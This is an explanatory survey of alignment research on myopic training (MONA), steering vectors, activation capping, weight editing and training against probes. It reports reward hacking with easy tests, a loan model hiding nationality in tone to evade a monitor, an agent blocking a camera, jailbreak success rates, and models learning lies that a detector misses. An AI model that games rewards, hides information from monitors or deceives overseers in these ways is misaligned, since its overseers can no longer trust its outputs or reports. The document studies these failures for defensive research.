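Feedback on individual steps doesn't prevent a model from gaming its rewards if training also rewards each step for what happens later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of a model that first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns one reward if the tests are correct and another if the program passes them. Tests that are correct but easy earn the first reward and make the second easier to get.

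Suppose a model writes tests and then a program that is scored on them. Easy and thorough tests both earn 0.9 for correctness, but the program earns 1.0 on easy tests and 0.6 on thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two rewards, giving 1.9 for easy tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) trains the test-writing step only on its own reward, which is 0.9 for both kinds of test, so training no longer favors the easy ones.

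A model trained this way would have no reason to plan ahead, so an overseer supplies the foresight. For each step,

reward = immediate reward + the overseer's approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The model can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer. This is close to Ought's proposal to supervise a process that people understand, with a precise rule about which later rewards training must ignore.

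Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the programming task, ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than MONA on the tests the model had written, but its programs did worse than MONA's on separate, high-quality tests.

In the second setting, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality, then made decisions from the summaries alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under the ordinary method, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's debt level favorably but called for caution with an otherwise identical English applicant. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. With MONA, changing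 the nationality did not affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as possible without that information.

In the third, a simulated agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera with one box so they could collect the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in only one box.

In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty for mentioning nationality, so the model earned a reward for mentioning it, but it still encoded nationality in the tone. They suspect that the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. The reward for correct loan decisions was apparently enough to produce the hidden code, so the experiment doesn't prove that penalizing a model for what a monitor finds teaches it to hide.

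The overseer also has to judge a step before its consequences are known. Otherwise, the overseer ends up rewarding any step that works, including cheating. When the researchers based approval on the decisions another model made from the summary, the hidden code returned.

MONA doesn't prevent a model from gaming a single step. The model could still write a program that lists the expected test answers, or mislead the overseer about how useful a step will be. Developers therefore have to keep steps small enough for people to judge. The method also rules out good strategies that people can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues cite a famous AlphaGo move that top Go players first took for a blunder. They considered better monitoring sufficient for the systems of early 2025 and don't recommend MONA for them. Their language-model experiments had only two steps, and no one has measured how much performance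 MONA would lose on long, realistic tasks.

### What this means for the bitter lesson

Sutton's claim that learning from more computation eventually beats built-in human knowledge holds up reasonably well here. AligNet works partly because it treats human judgments as data to learn from and leaves most of a network's structure in place. The benefit may also shrink as models are trained on more data. In the 2023 experiment, human choices added 2.2 points to the accuracy of one CLIP model when it learned from five examples, but only 1.2 points to that of a model of the same design trained on about two billion images. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the difference is in the direction Sutton would predict. DeepSeek's success with rewarding final answers also fits his argument.

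The argument stops applying when a system can influence how its own work is graded, as the model in the programming experiment could. More computation would probably have made that model better at writing easy tests. In Go, the rules determine who has won, so limiting a system to moves people understand only makes it weaker. When a system can influence its own grade, limiting it to strategies people understand can improve its work, but developers have to weigh that gain against the good strategies the limit excludes.

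## Do direct changes to activations and weights stay contained?

Engineers can change a model's activations directly while it runs, or rewrite particular weights, instead of training it gradually on many examples of human judgments. They usually have one target, such as a trait or a fact, and want everything else to stay the same. In experiments, these changes often alter the target as intended, but they have also affected which harmful requests a model refuses, how well it writes and which documents it treats as true. Tests that cover only the target miss many of these side effects.

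### Adding a direction to the activations

Steerling-8B has named concepts for engineers to adjust. In an ordinary model, they first have to find a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, use a common method. They take multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the trait and the other shows its opposite. They run the model on each question twice, once with each answer, and record the activations h at one layer. The steering vector v is the average difference:

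v = average of (h with the trait − h without the trait)

While the model runs, software then replaces h with

h + m × v

The number m sets the strength of the push, and a negative m weakens the trait. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the activations average (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 2) without it, the difference v is (2, −1). With m at 0.5, adding m times v changes activations of (4, 4) to (5, 3.5).

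The software adds the same vector whether the model is writing a poem or refusing a dangerous request. The vector also contains anything else that differed consistently between the two sets of answers. Because a network encodes many concepts in overlapping directions, strengthening one trait can also strengthen or weaken others.

### Stepping in only when activations leave their normal range

*Activation capping* is a more selective form of steering that Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed in *The Assistant Axis* to keep chatbots in character. Companies train a language model to play a helpful assistant, but the model has already learned from its training text to imitate many other characters, and it can slip into them.

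The team studied three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, asked every role the same 240 questions and averaged the activations for each role. They then subtracted the average across roles from the average for the model's ordinary responses, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie toward one end, and roles such as bard and ghost lie toward the other.

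To cap the activations, software first computes their projection on the axis, p = h · v, which measures how far they lie along it when v has length 1. If p is below a threshold τ, the software moves the activations just far enough to reach it:

new h = h − min(p − τ, 0) × v

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and τ is 2. Activations of (3, 1) have a projection of 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, which is 0.6 above τ, so min(0.6, 0) is zero and nothing changes. Activations of (1, 0.5) have a projection of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, which is 1 below τ, so the software adds v once. This gives (1.6, 1.3), which has a projection of 2. Ordinary steering would have changed both sets of activations by the same amount.

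Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. These jailbreaks asked the model to adopt a character likely to comply. Without intervention, they succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on Qwen and Llama, although Anthropic, which supported the research, puts the figure at roughly 50%. Capping did not lower scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics or emotional intelligence, and a few settings raised them slightly.

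Even a 60% reduction would leave at least a quarter of these attempts successful. The researchers used the same tests to choose which layers to cap and where to set the threshold, so the results may be somewhat optimistic. The threshold they chose was close to the average projection of the model's ordinary responses, so capping must adjust many of those responses too. The stable test scores suggest that these adjustments did little damage.

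Models also left the assistant role without anyone trying to make them. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In one conversation, Llama acted as a distressed user's romantic companion and eventually encouraged thoughts of suicide. In another, Qwen endorsed a user's growing belief that they were awakening its consciousness. When the researchers capped the activations and replayed the users' messages, neither model repeated the harmful behavior. Both examples are individual conversations with simulated users.

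The axis measures distance from the assistant role, which correlated only loosely with harmful responses on the next turn (0.39 to 0.52). An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant role, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers. Capping would pull both back toward it. A novelist who asks for a convincing ghost might get a blander one, and none of the four capability tests would detect this.

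### Steering after training or during it

Fine-tuning can change a model's character in ways its developers didn't intend. In 2025, researchers found that training models on flawed data, such as wrong answers to mathematics problems, could make them more malicious, more flattering and more likely to invent facts. They built a steering vector for each trait, which they called a *persona vector*, and tried two ways of using these vectors.

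The first was to finish the training and then subtract the vector whenever the model ran. This reduced the unwanted trait but also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

In the second, *preventative steering*, engineers use a vector to push the model toward the unwanted trait during training, then remove the vector afterwards. Suppose a model rates 1 on a scale of flattery and the training data favors answers that rate 5. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights until the model flatters at about 5. If steering already supplies the missing 4 points, the weights need to change little in that direction to fit the data. When the engineers remove the vector, the model returns to about 1.

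Preventative steering limited the unwanted traits with little or no loss on MMLU. It also seemed harmless when the training data had no flaws. In a preliminary test, the researchers steered a model toward malice while training it on correct medical advice. The model scored 72.4 on MMLU before training, 72.3 after training with steering, and 68.8 after the same training without steering.

But a general-knowledge test can't show whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that the original research did not test this, although other studies had found that steering at run time can weaken refusals.

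### When an unrelated trait changes what a model refuses

Li and colleagues measured that effect on six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They steered the models toward traits with no obvious connection to refusal, such as openness and self-awareness, and counted how often the models answered harmful requests. Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised the rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. The changes were usually below 15 points without a jailbreak, but some traits raised the rate by more than 30 points with simple jailbreaks.

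The effect of steering toward a trait was hard to predict from the trait's name. Steering toward flattery generally made models answer harmful requests more often, as one might expect, but steering toward coordinating with other AI systems, which sounds more worrying, made them answer such requests less often.

The geometry of the steering vectors was a better guide. Earlier research had found that a single direction in the activations largely controls whether a model refuses a request. Engineers can estimate this refusal direction by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. The *cosine similarity* between this direction and a steering vector is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If a vector has length 5 and a similarity of −0.3 to the refusal direction, adding it once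 moves the activations 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 units away from refusing, whatever trait it was meant to strengthen.

In five of the six models, this similarity accounted for at least 85% of the variation in how much different vectors changed the rate of harmful answers. In the smallest model, Qwen 3B, it accounted for 2%. These figures come from the jailbreak that showed the clearest effect, so the relationship may be weaker for others. Among the larger Qwen models, the same degree of similarity had a greater effect as model size increased. If that trend continues, a vector checked on a small model could do more damage in a larger one.

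Removing the refusal direction from a steering vector is an obvious remedy. Li and colleagues found that it helped, but Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, report that it often leaves most of the damage in place, because refusal depends on more than one direction. They had an algorithm learn which direction to remove from each vector. If r is that direction, with length 1, the corrected vector is

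v − (r · v) × r

which leaves no part of v along r. The algorithm looks for an r whose removal brings back refusals of harmful requests. It must also keep the effect on the intended trait and avoid extra refusals of harmless requests.

The table shows the average share of harmful requests that each model answered, across three traits and seven conditions, six of which used jailbreaks:

| Steering | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
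|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Vector without the known refusal direction | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Vector without the learned direction | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors made both Qwen models safer than they were without steering. The correction also worked against three kinds of jailbreak that the algorithm had not seen. On average, the corrected vectors kept 87.6% of the intended effect on Qwen 14B and slightly strengthened it on the other two models. Refusals of ordinary requests hardly changed. For harmless requests that sound dangerous, the refusal rate rose by at most 3.2 points compared with no steering.

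Another experiment on Llama shows why the algorithm needs all three requirements. When Li and Kasneci dropped the two that protect the trait and harmless requests, the rate of harmful answers fell slightly below its original level, but the refusal rate on harmless requests rose by 50 percentage points. This version would have looked the best if they had counted only harmful answers. Guide Labs counted only harmful answers when it reported its safety edits to Steerling-8B.

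These results are strong evidence that engineers can separate a vector's effect on refusals from its effect on a trait. But the main experiments used fairly small models and covered only the three traits that were easiest to steer. The algorithm also needs examples of the side effect it is meant to remove, so it can't protect behavior that nobody thought to measure.

### Is steering better than asking?

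People can also change a model's behavior by telling it what they want. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with direct changes to activations and weights, using an evaluation suite called SteerScope. The researchers tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Nineteen methods steer activations, two use prompts and two use fine-tuning. The task was to make the models express up to 500 different concepts in their answers. The researchers combined eleven measures of side effects, including fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks.

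The strongest simple alternative was a short prompt that a language model wrote for each concept. On both models, no steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than this prompt without also causing more side effects. Side effects generally grew with steering strength.

The table gives part of the results for the smaller model, with each method at the strength that worked best overall. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 2. The first column shows how much more clearly the answers expressed the concept than before, and the other columns show how much less relevant they became to the user's request. The last column averages Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

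| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR, a learned steering method | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Average-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The average-difference vector, the simplest kind of steering, had a small intended effect and large side effects. A-PSR, which learns its direction from examples and varies its strength from word to word, expressed the concepts most clearly, but its answers lost over four times as much relevance as answers produced by prompting. For most methods, the intended effect carried over fairly well to other languages, but the side effects were larger there.

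The comparison depends on giving all eleven side effects equal weight, and on two small, old models. It also measures how well a method adds a concept to an answer, which prompts do easily. Capping is meant instead to hold a model in its role when the conversation pulls it away, and a prompt is part of that same conversation. SteerScope therefore gives engineers a good reason to try a prompt first when they want a certain style or topic, but it is weaker evidence about steering as a safeguard. Engineers can also adjust the strength of steering, which they can't do with a prompt.

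Some engineers try to limit the damage by penalizing strong interventions. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, argue that the length of a steering vector is the wrong thing to penalize, because two vectors of equal length can have very different effects. A language model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. A vector that raises every score by 1 leaves the probabilities as they were. One that raises some scores and lowers others changes them. For a vector u added just before the model computes its scores, their penalty is

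½ × variance of the changes in score caused by u

where likelier words count for more. If two words are equally likely and u raises both scores by 1, the variance and the penalty are zero. If u raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1, the variance is 1 and the penalty is 0.5. The formula closely tracks the real change in the probabilities only when the push is small.

The method searches for vectors that score high on an automatic evaluator while keeping this penalty low. In six of seven combinations of model and task, its answers scored higher than those from the alternatives. They were about as coherent and varied as answers picked by generating several ordinary ones and keeping the best. The method still depends on the evaluator, and a penalty for unusual output doesn't distinguish harmful changes from useful ones.

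### One setting for every situation

Researchers can often make steering look good by tuning its strength for each test, but a company that deploys a steered model has to choose one strength and keep it. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) held the strength fixed for each of four steering methods and tested whether the method reliably produces the intended behavior, preserves the model's general abilities, and still works when the prompt changes.

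Full verdicts were published for one behavior, refusing requests, and cover two methods applied to four models. All eight combinations failed the first check, four passed the second and one passed the third. The first check requires strong control, a clear improvement and consistent results all at once, so steering can have an effect and still fail it. On Llama 2 7B, for example, the average-difference method failed even though it raised the share of right choices from 66% to 78%. But on a test of invented facts, two of the four methods cut the same model's accuracy from 58% to 28%.

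Prompts that asked the model to play a role weakened steering in some cases and strengthened it in others. Encoding the questions as strings of letters and digits nearly always removed the effect of steering. On the test of invented facts, the average-difference method had raised the probability of the intended answer from 59% to 78% on Llama 2 7B, and the encoding reduced it to 49%. But the probability with encoding was near 50% in all four models, about what guessing between two answers would give. The models may have been unable to read the encoded questions, in which case the result is weak evidence about steering.

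### Changing one fact in the weights

To correct a fact permanently, engineers have to edit the weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced a method called ROME (rank-one model editing), which treats one of a network's weight matrices as a memory. When the model reads a name such as "Paris", its activations form a *key*, k. Multiplying the matrix W by the key produces a *value*, which carries information about Paris to later layers. ROME changes W so that this key produces a new value and other keys produce nearly the same values as before. In its simplest form, the edit is

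new W = W + (new value − old value) × kᵀ / (k · k)

where kᵀ is the key written as a row. The full method also uses statistics from Wikipedia text to protect the keys that occur most often.

For example, let W be the single row (2, 5), and let the key for Paris be (1, 0). The old value is 2. To make it 7, the edit adds (5, 0) to W, which becomes (7, 5). A subject with the key (0, 1) still gets the value 5. But the value for a subject with the key (0.8, 0.6), which partly overlaps with the key for Paris, changes from 1.6 + 3 = 4.6 to 5.6 + 3 = 8.6. The edit stays contained only to the extent that other subjects' keys don't overlap with the key for Paris.

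After an edit, researchers usually check that the model gives the new answer, gives it again when someone rephrases the question, and doesn't change its answers about similar subjects. If an edit makes the model say that Paris is in another country, it should still say that Marseille is in France.

### Finding a fact doesn't show where to edit it

ROME's designers used a technique called causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. A model might give "Seattle" a 92% probability of completing a sentence about the Space Needle's location. Researchers add random noise to the activations for "Space Needle", and the probability falls to almost zero. They then restore the original activations in a few layers at a time. If restoring certain layers raises the probability of "Seattle" again, those layers seem to carry the fact.

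*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that where tracing locates a fact in a model is not a reliable guide to where engineers should edit it. The study tested 652 facts known to GPT-J, an early open language model. At the layer ROME normally edits, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

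Hase and colleagues found that ROME worked in almost every layer they tried, including layers where tracing had found little of the fact. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override information from others. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, since location might matter more for those edits, but tracing was hardly more useful.

This weakens one argument for editing models. Barez proposes judging an explanation of a model by whether an intervention based on it works. But in GPT-J, an edit could work perfectly in a layer that tracing had given no reason to choose, so its success didn't confirm where the fact was stored. The experiments covered simple facts in small models, and edits to something like bias might behave differently. Even so, an engineer who fixes a fault still needs separate evidence that the edited component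 caused it.

### After a thousand edits

Facts change constantly, so a company that relied on editing would have to edit the same model repeatedly, and small disturbances can add up. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, trace the resulting loss of general ability to the gradual disruption of the few directions along which each weight matrix amplifies its input most. Their method, REVIVE, keeps edits away from these directions, and it preserved much more of the models' general ability in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

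An edited model may score well on tests and still be damaged. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) studied what happens when a document contradicts a model's memory. This is common because many AI systems look up documents before they answer. Anand made 1,000 edits to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it only on facts that none of the edits had targeted.

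One editing method, a cautious form of fine-tuning, left the model's MMLU score unchanged at 62.75% but made the model much worse at telling when to trust a document. In the quarter of cases where it was most confident, its error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. Random weight changes of the same size had almost no effect, so the damage came from the editing itself. Anand also had the model answer questions using retrieved documents, some of them outdated or misleading. Its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after the fine-tuning edits, and to 45.4% after edits with MEMIT, a successor to ROME. Every question in this test came with conflicting documents, which is much harsher than normal use.

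Anand cites 2025 research in which editing also left models underconfident about the edited facts. This is less serious than misplaced confidence about unedited facts, which users have no reason to check.

Anand tested five combinations of model and editing method, using published settings where they existed. After 1,000 edits, three of the five scored no better than chance on MMLU, including one that used AlphaEdit, a method designed to protect unrelated knowledge. Yet all three models gave the new answer for every edited fact, and the check on similar subjects showed nothing unusual.

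A broken model can pass that check because of how researchers often define it. In the version Hase and colleagues used, the score falls only if the probability of the new answer changes for a similar subject. Suppose an edit moves Paris to Sweden. If the model then produces nonsense about Marseille, but the probability of "Sweden" stays the same, it still gets a full score. Anand's results come from two small models, and on one of them the size of the effect varied threefold with the order of the edits. But they still show that the three standard checks can't establish that an edit is contained.

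A different model design might keep edits contained. *EngramEdit* (2026) works on models that store information about short word sequences in a separate memory. It edits only selected entries in that memory and penalizes large changes to entries the model uses often. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks, with a larger drop on one of them. This is promising, but a high average on general tasks doesn't rule out the damage seen in Anand's cautiously edited model. That model kept its whole MMLU score but lost its ability to judge evidence.

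## Does training on internal signals keep them informative?

Engineers can also train a model on readings of its activations. For example, if a probe detects dishonesty in a model's answers, training can adjust the model until the probe no longer does. Either the model has become more honest or the probe has stopped working, and experiments have produced both results. The outcome depends on how many bad answers the probe misses, whether it keeps up as the model changes, and whether anything else in training rewards the bad behavior.

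### From a probe's score to a training signal

People choose the property that a probe should detect, such as harmfulness, and label examples of text with and without it. An algorithm then finds weights w and an offset b for the score

z = w · h + b

so that z is positive when the activations h come from harmful text and negative when they don't. If h is (2, 1), w is (0.5, −0.3) and b is −0.2, then z = 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5, and the probe reports harm.

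Engineers can use this score as a loss or as a reward. With a loss, the training algorithm calculates how each of the model's weights affects the score, then changes the weights to lower it. That may change the activations without changing the answer. With a reward, the score only determines which of the model's answers become more likely. Engineers can then run the probe on a separate, unchanged copy of the model, so that changes to the trained model's activations alone don't affect the reward. In both cases, people decide when to stop training.

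Penalizing bad reasoning in a model's written trace has led models to hide it, and critics expect the same to happen with activations.

### Frozen and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, tested this with probes as the only signal for safer behavior. The researchers used two small models that answered harmful requests: Mistral 7B, which had no safeguards, and a version of Llama 3 8B whose tendency to refuse had been removed. They fitted the probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. The models then wrote new answers, and training minimized

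average of max(0, 1 + z) + β × drift

The first term is zero when every word fragment scores −1 or lower. Fragments that score 0.5, −0.4 and −1.2 contribute 1.5, 0.6 and 0, for an average of 0.7. Drift measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and β is its weight. If drift is 0.02 and β is 16, the total is 0.7 + 0.32 = 1.02. The researchers measured drift only on harmless exchanges, so it didn't penalize changes in the model's answers to harmful requests.

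They compared *frozen* probes, which stayed the same throughout, with *updated* probes. After each change to the model, software ran the original labeled examples through it again and adjusted the updated probes to its new activations. The researchers tried both a single probe and a set of 16 with curved boundaries. From each run, they kept the version with the least harmful answers that retained at least 95% of the original model's utility, its average score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. The table shows how harmful the models' answers were on 40 new requests, from 0 to 1, and their utility:

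| Training | Mistral: harmfulness | Mistral: utility | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| One frozen probe | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 16 frozen probes | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| One updated probe | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 16 updated probes | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.56 |

Small differences in this table mean little, because elsewhere the paper reports scores 0.03 to 0.13 higher than this table does for the models trained with updated probes, on the same requests. The gap between frozen and updated probes is much larger than that.

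Frozen probes failed because training moved the activations for harmful and harmless text together. Suppose harmful text scores 1 and harmless text scores −1. If training lowers both by 3, they score −2 and −4, so the loss is zero, although the model may still write the same harmful answers. The scores are still 2 apart, so a new probe could separate them with a boundary at −3. An updated probe moves its boundary this way after each step, so shifting all the activations no longer keeps the loss low for long.

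### What the trained models wrote

A model can get a low harmfulness score without refusing. With updated probes, at most 1% of answers to harmful requests were explicit refusals. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model said a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers promised harmful instructions but contained nothing usable, or broke down into repeated sentences and lists of numbers. The researchers acknowledge that a probe can penalize a bad answer without specifying what a good one would be.

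This could confuse people with legitimate questions. The models refused at most 6% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, but that test counts only refusals, so it may miss answers that misread the question. Llama's instruction-following score also fell from 0.58 to 0.51 with either kind of updated probe, a drop that the average utility score partly hides.

The new behavior was also fragile. The Llama model trained with 16 updated probes had a harmfulness of 0.09, which rose to 0.83 after fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations. Standard Llama, which has ordinary safety training, stayed near 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. A company that adapted a probe-trained model to its own data could therefore remove the safeguards by accident.

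Training for honesty produced more sensible answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against updated probes for dishonesty, then tested it with 100 prompts that push a model to contradict the beliefs it states when asked plainly. Asked to prove that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented suppressed records and whistleblowers, while a trained version objected that the animal was real. The share of answers consistent with the model's stated beliefs rose from 47% to 63% with one probe per layer, 70% with sets of 16 probes with curved boundaries, and 75% with sets of probes with straight boundaries. All three trained versions kept at least 95% of the original's utility.

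### Can a new probe still detect the property?

The researchers then fitted new probes to the trained models. They measured how often a probe gave a harmful example a higher score than a harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. The figures were 88% and 89% for the original models, and 85% to 90% for the models trained with updated probes. For dishonesty, they were 99% before training and 98% to 99% after.

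This is good evidence that training didn't erase the distinction between harmful and harmless text. But the examples came from an existing dataset, so the test shows only that a probe can detect harm when the model processes other people's text. A safety team also needs to detect harm in what the trained model writes, including the few harmful answers it still gives after training.

The dishonesty probes were also much less accurate on the prompts that had shown the gain in honesty, even before training. New probes scored 73% on those prompts for the original model and 69% to 72% for the trained ones, so training hardly changed the result.

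### Learning which lies go undetected

Probes can also influence training by helping people label data. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) simulated reviewers who preferred a deceptive answer to a truthful one unless a lie detector exposed it. In one example, an executive asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The assistant's records show that it recommended unsuitable content to children, but the deceptive answer denies any problem. The detector was a probe fitted to 5% of about 65,000 such examples, and it helped label the rest.

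An undetected lie earned 2 points, the truth earned 1 and a detected lie lost 1. If the detector caught a random share c of lies, lying would earn an average of

2 × (1 − c) − c = 2 − 3c

Telling the truth would then earn more points on average than lying whenever the detector caught more than a third of lies. A model trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies still lied in 93% of its answers. It had learned to tell the kinds of lies that the detector missed, which earned the full 2 points. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, the trained model lied in only 8% of its answers.

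Both models learned through reinforcement learning on their own answers. Cundy and Gleave also tried *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers. When they used DPO with a detector that caught 82% of lies, the resulting model lied in 15% of its answers. DPO never scored the model's own answers, so the model had fewer chances to learn what the detector missed.

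The strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model also affected how often the model lied. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while a strong one brought lying close to zero. But the original model was already fairly honest, and the strong penalty mostly preserved that honesty. If the original model lied, a strong penalty could preserve the lying just as well.

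### Rewarding corrections to false claims

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to teach Google's Gemma 3 12B to correct its own false claims. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe rates a claim as likely to be false, the model can keep, retract or correct it. Other probes score the retractions and corrections, and those scores become part of the reward.

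Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, labeled the examples for these probes using web searches. People chose the goal and the questions but left most of the labeling to AI. Using the trained probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps. Having Gemini score every correction would have cost an estimated $344,000.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of these 58 percentage points, 10 came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place and 13 from corrections to individual claims. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more accurate. Most of the gain therefore depends on running probes whenever people use the model. Without training, the same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced the original model's false claims by about 30%.

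When nobody inserted corrections, the model made about as many claims per answer after training as before (63.4 and 63.6), so it did not reduce its false claims by saying less. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and its scores on nine other tests changed by at most one point.

The probes read the original model's activations as it processed the trained model's text, so the trained model could raise its reward only by changing what it wrote. This made the reward harder to game. The other parts of the reward required readable, relevant text, which discouraged strange wording that might fool a probe. After training, the reward probes picked out good corrections about equally well whether they read the original model's activations or the trained model's. Prasad and colleagues caution that the model might still learn to evade the probes with more training.

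The accuracy figures depend heavily on Gemini, which both labeled the probes' training examples and judged the final answers. If it wrongly accepted a certain kind of claim, the probes could learn the same mistake and the evaluation could miss it. The researchers checked its judgments by hand, which reduces but doesn't remove this risk.

### Choosing what the data teaches

People can also use a model's internals to inspect training data before the model learns from it. Goodfire, the company behind *Features as Rewards*, wants engineers to see what an example would teach a model and then change what the model learns from it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested this on Dolci, a widely used dataset of preferred and rejected answers.

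The software breaks a model's activations into thousands of *features*, such as one for refusals or religious texts. It groups related features and compares how often each group appears in preferred and rejected answers. A person can then review the largest differences and decide which the model should learn. For Llama 3.1 8B, the comparison predicted 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed during training. Predictions about particular kinds of request were less accurate, at 58%.

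The inspection showed that some of Dolci's preferred answers complied with unsafe requests, and models trained on the data became more willing to comply with such requests. Some examples rewarded flattery in discussions of physics, and others rewarded answers with links to sensitive resources. The trained model often invented such links.

Once people have found an unwanted lesson, they can remove the examples that teach it or change the reward:

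new reward = old reward − λ × feature score

Suppose a preferred answer has a reward of 3 and an emoji score of 2, while the rejected answer has a reward of 2 and no emoji. With λ at 1, subtracting the emoji score lowers the preferred answer's reward to 1, so training no longer favors it. People can reverse the sign to encourage a feature instead. In four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, changing the reward was the most consistent way to restore refusals of harmful requests without causing more refusals of harmless ones.

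The edits were less precise when concepts overlapped. Discouraging one kind of formatting, such as bold text, often reduced others, such as tables. Four behaviors were tied to particular kinds of request, such as flattery about physics, and only one of them, inventing links, fell by a statistically significant amount.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to strengthen refusals with the reverse of preventative steering. They steered the model away from refusing while it learned from the preferred answers, so that training would have to compensate. Afterwards, the refusal direction had less effect on the model's behavior, even when they recalculated it from the trained model. Steering toward refusals on the rejected answers instead preserved more of its effect. Engineers who use a direction in training therefore need to check that it still works afterwards.

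### When honest behavior is the easier solution

*Features as Rewards* and the Zurich and Tübingen experiment both used frozen probes, but the model's answers improved in the first and the probes failed in the second. One difference is that the probes in *Features as Rewards* read an unchanged model, while the failed probes read the model in training, which could satisfy them by shifting its activations. Reading an unchanged model isn't enough, though, because the lie detector in Cundy and Gleave's experiment also read one, and the model in training evaded it by changing its wording.

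The incentives also differed. In the lie-detector experiment, an undetected lie received twice the reward of the truth. The reward in the experiment with false claims was not meant to favor convincing falsehoods, so the most direct way to increase it was to write better corrections.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, made a similar point in a 2026 case for studying such training. Training tends to find the easiest solution, so a probe has to be very robust if a model can perform well only by defeating it. If the model can also perform well by behaving well, defeating the probe only has to be the harder option. Nanda added that all training rewards imperfect measures of what people want, and saw no fundamental reason to allow this for outputs but forbid it for internals. Internals might also help people specify goals that outputs can't capture, such as doing the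 right thing for the right reason.

### Keeping a test out of training

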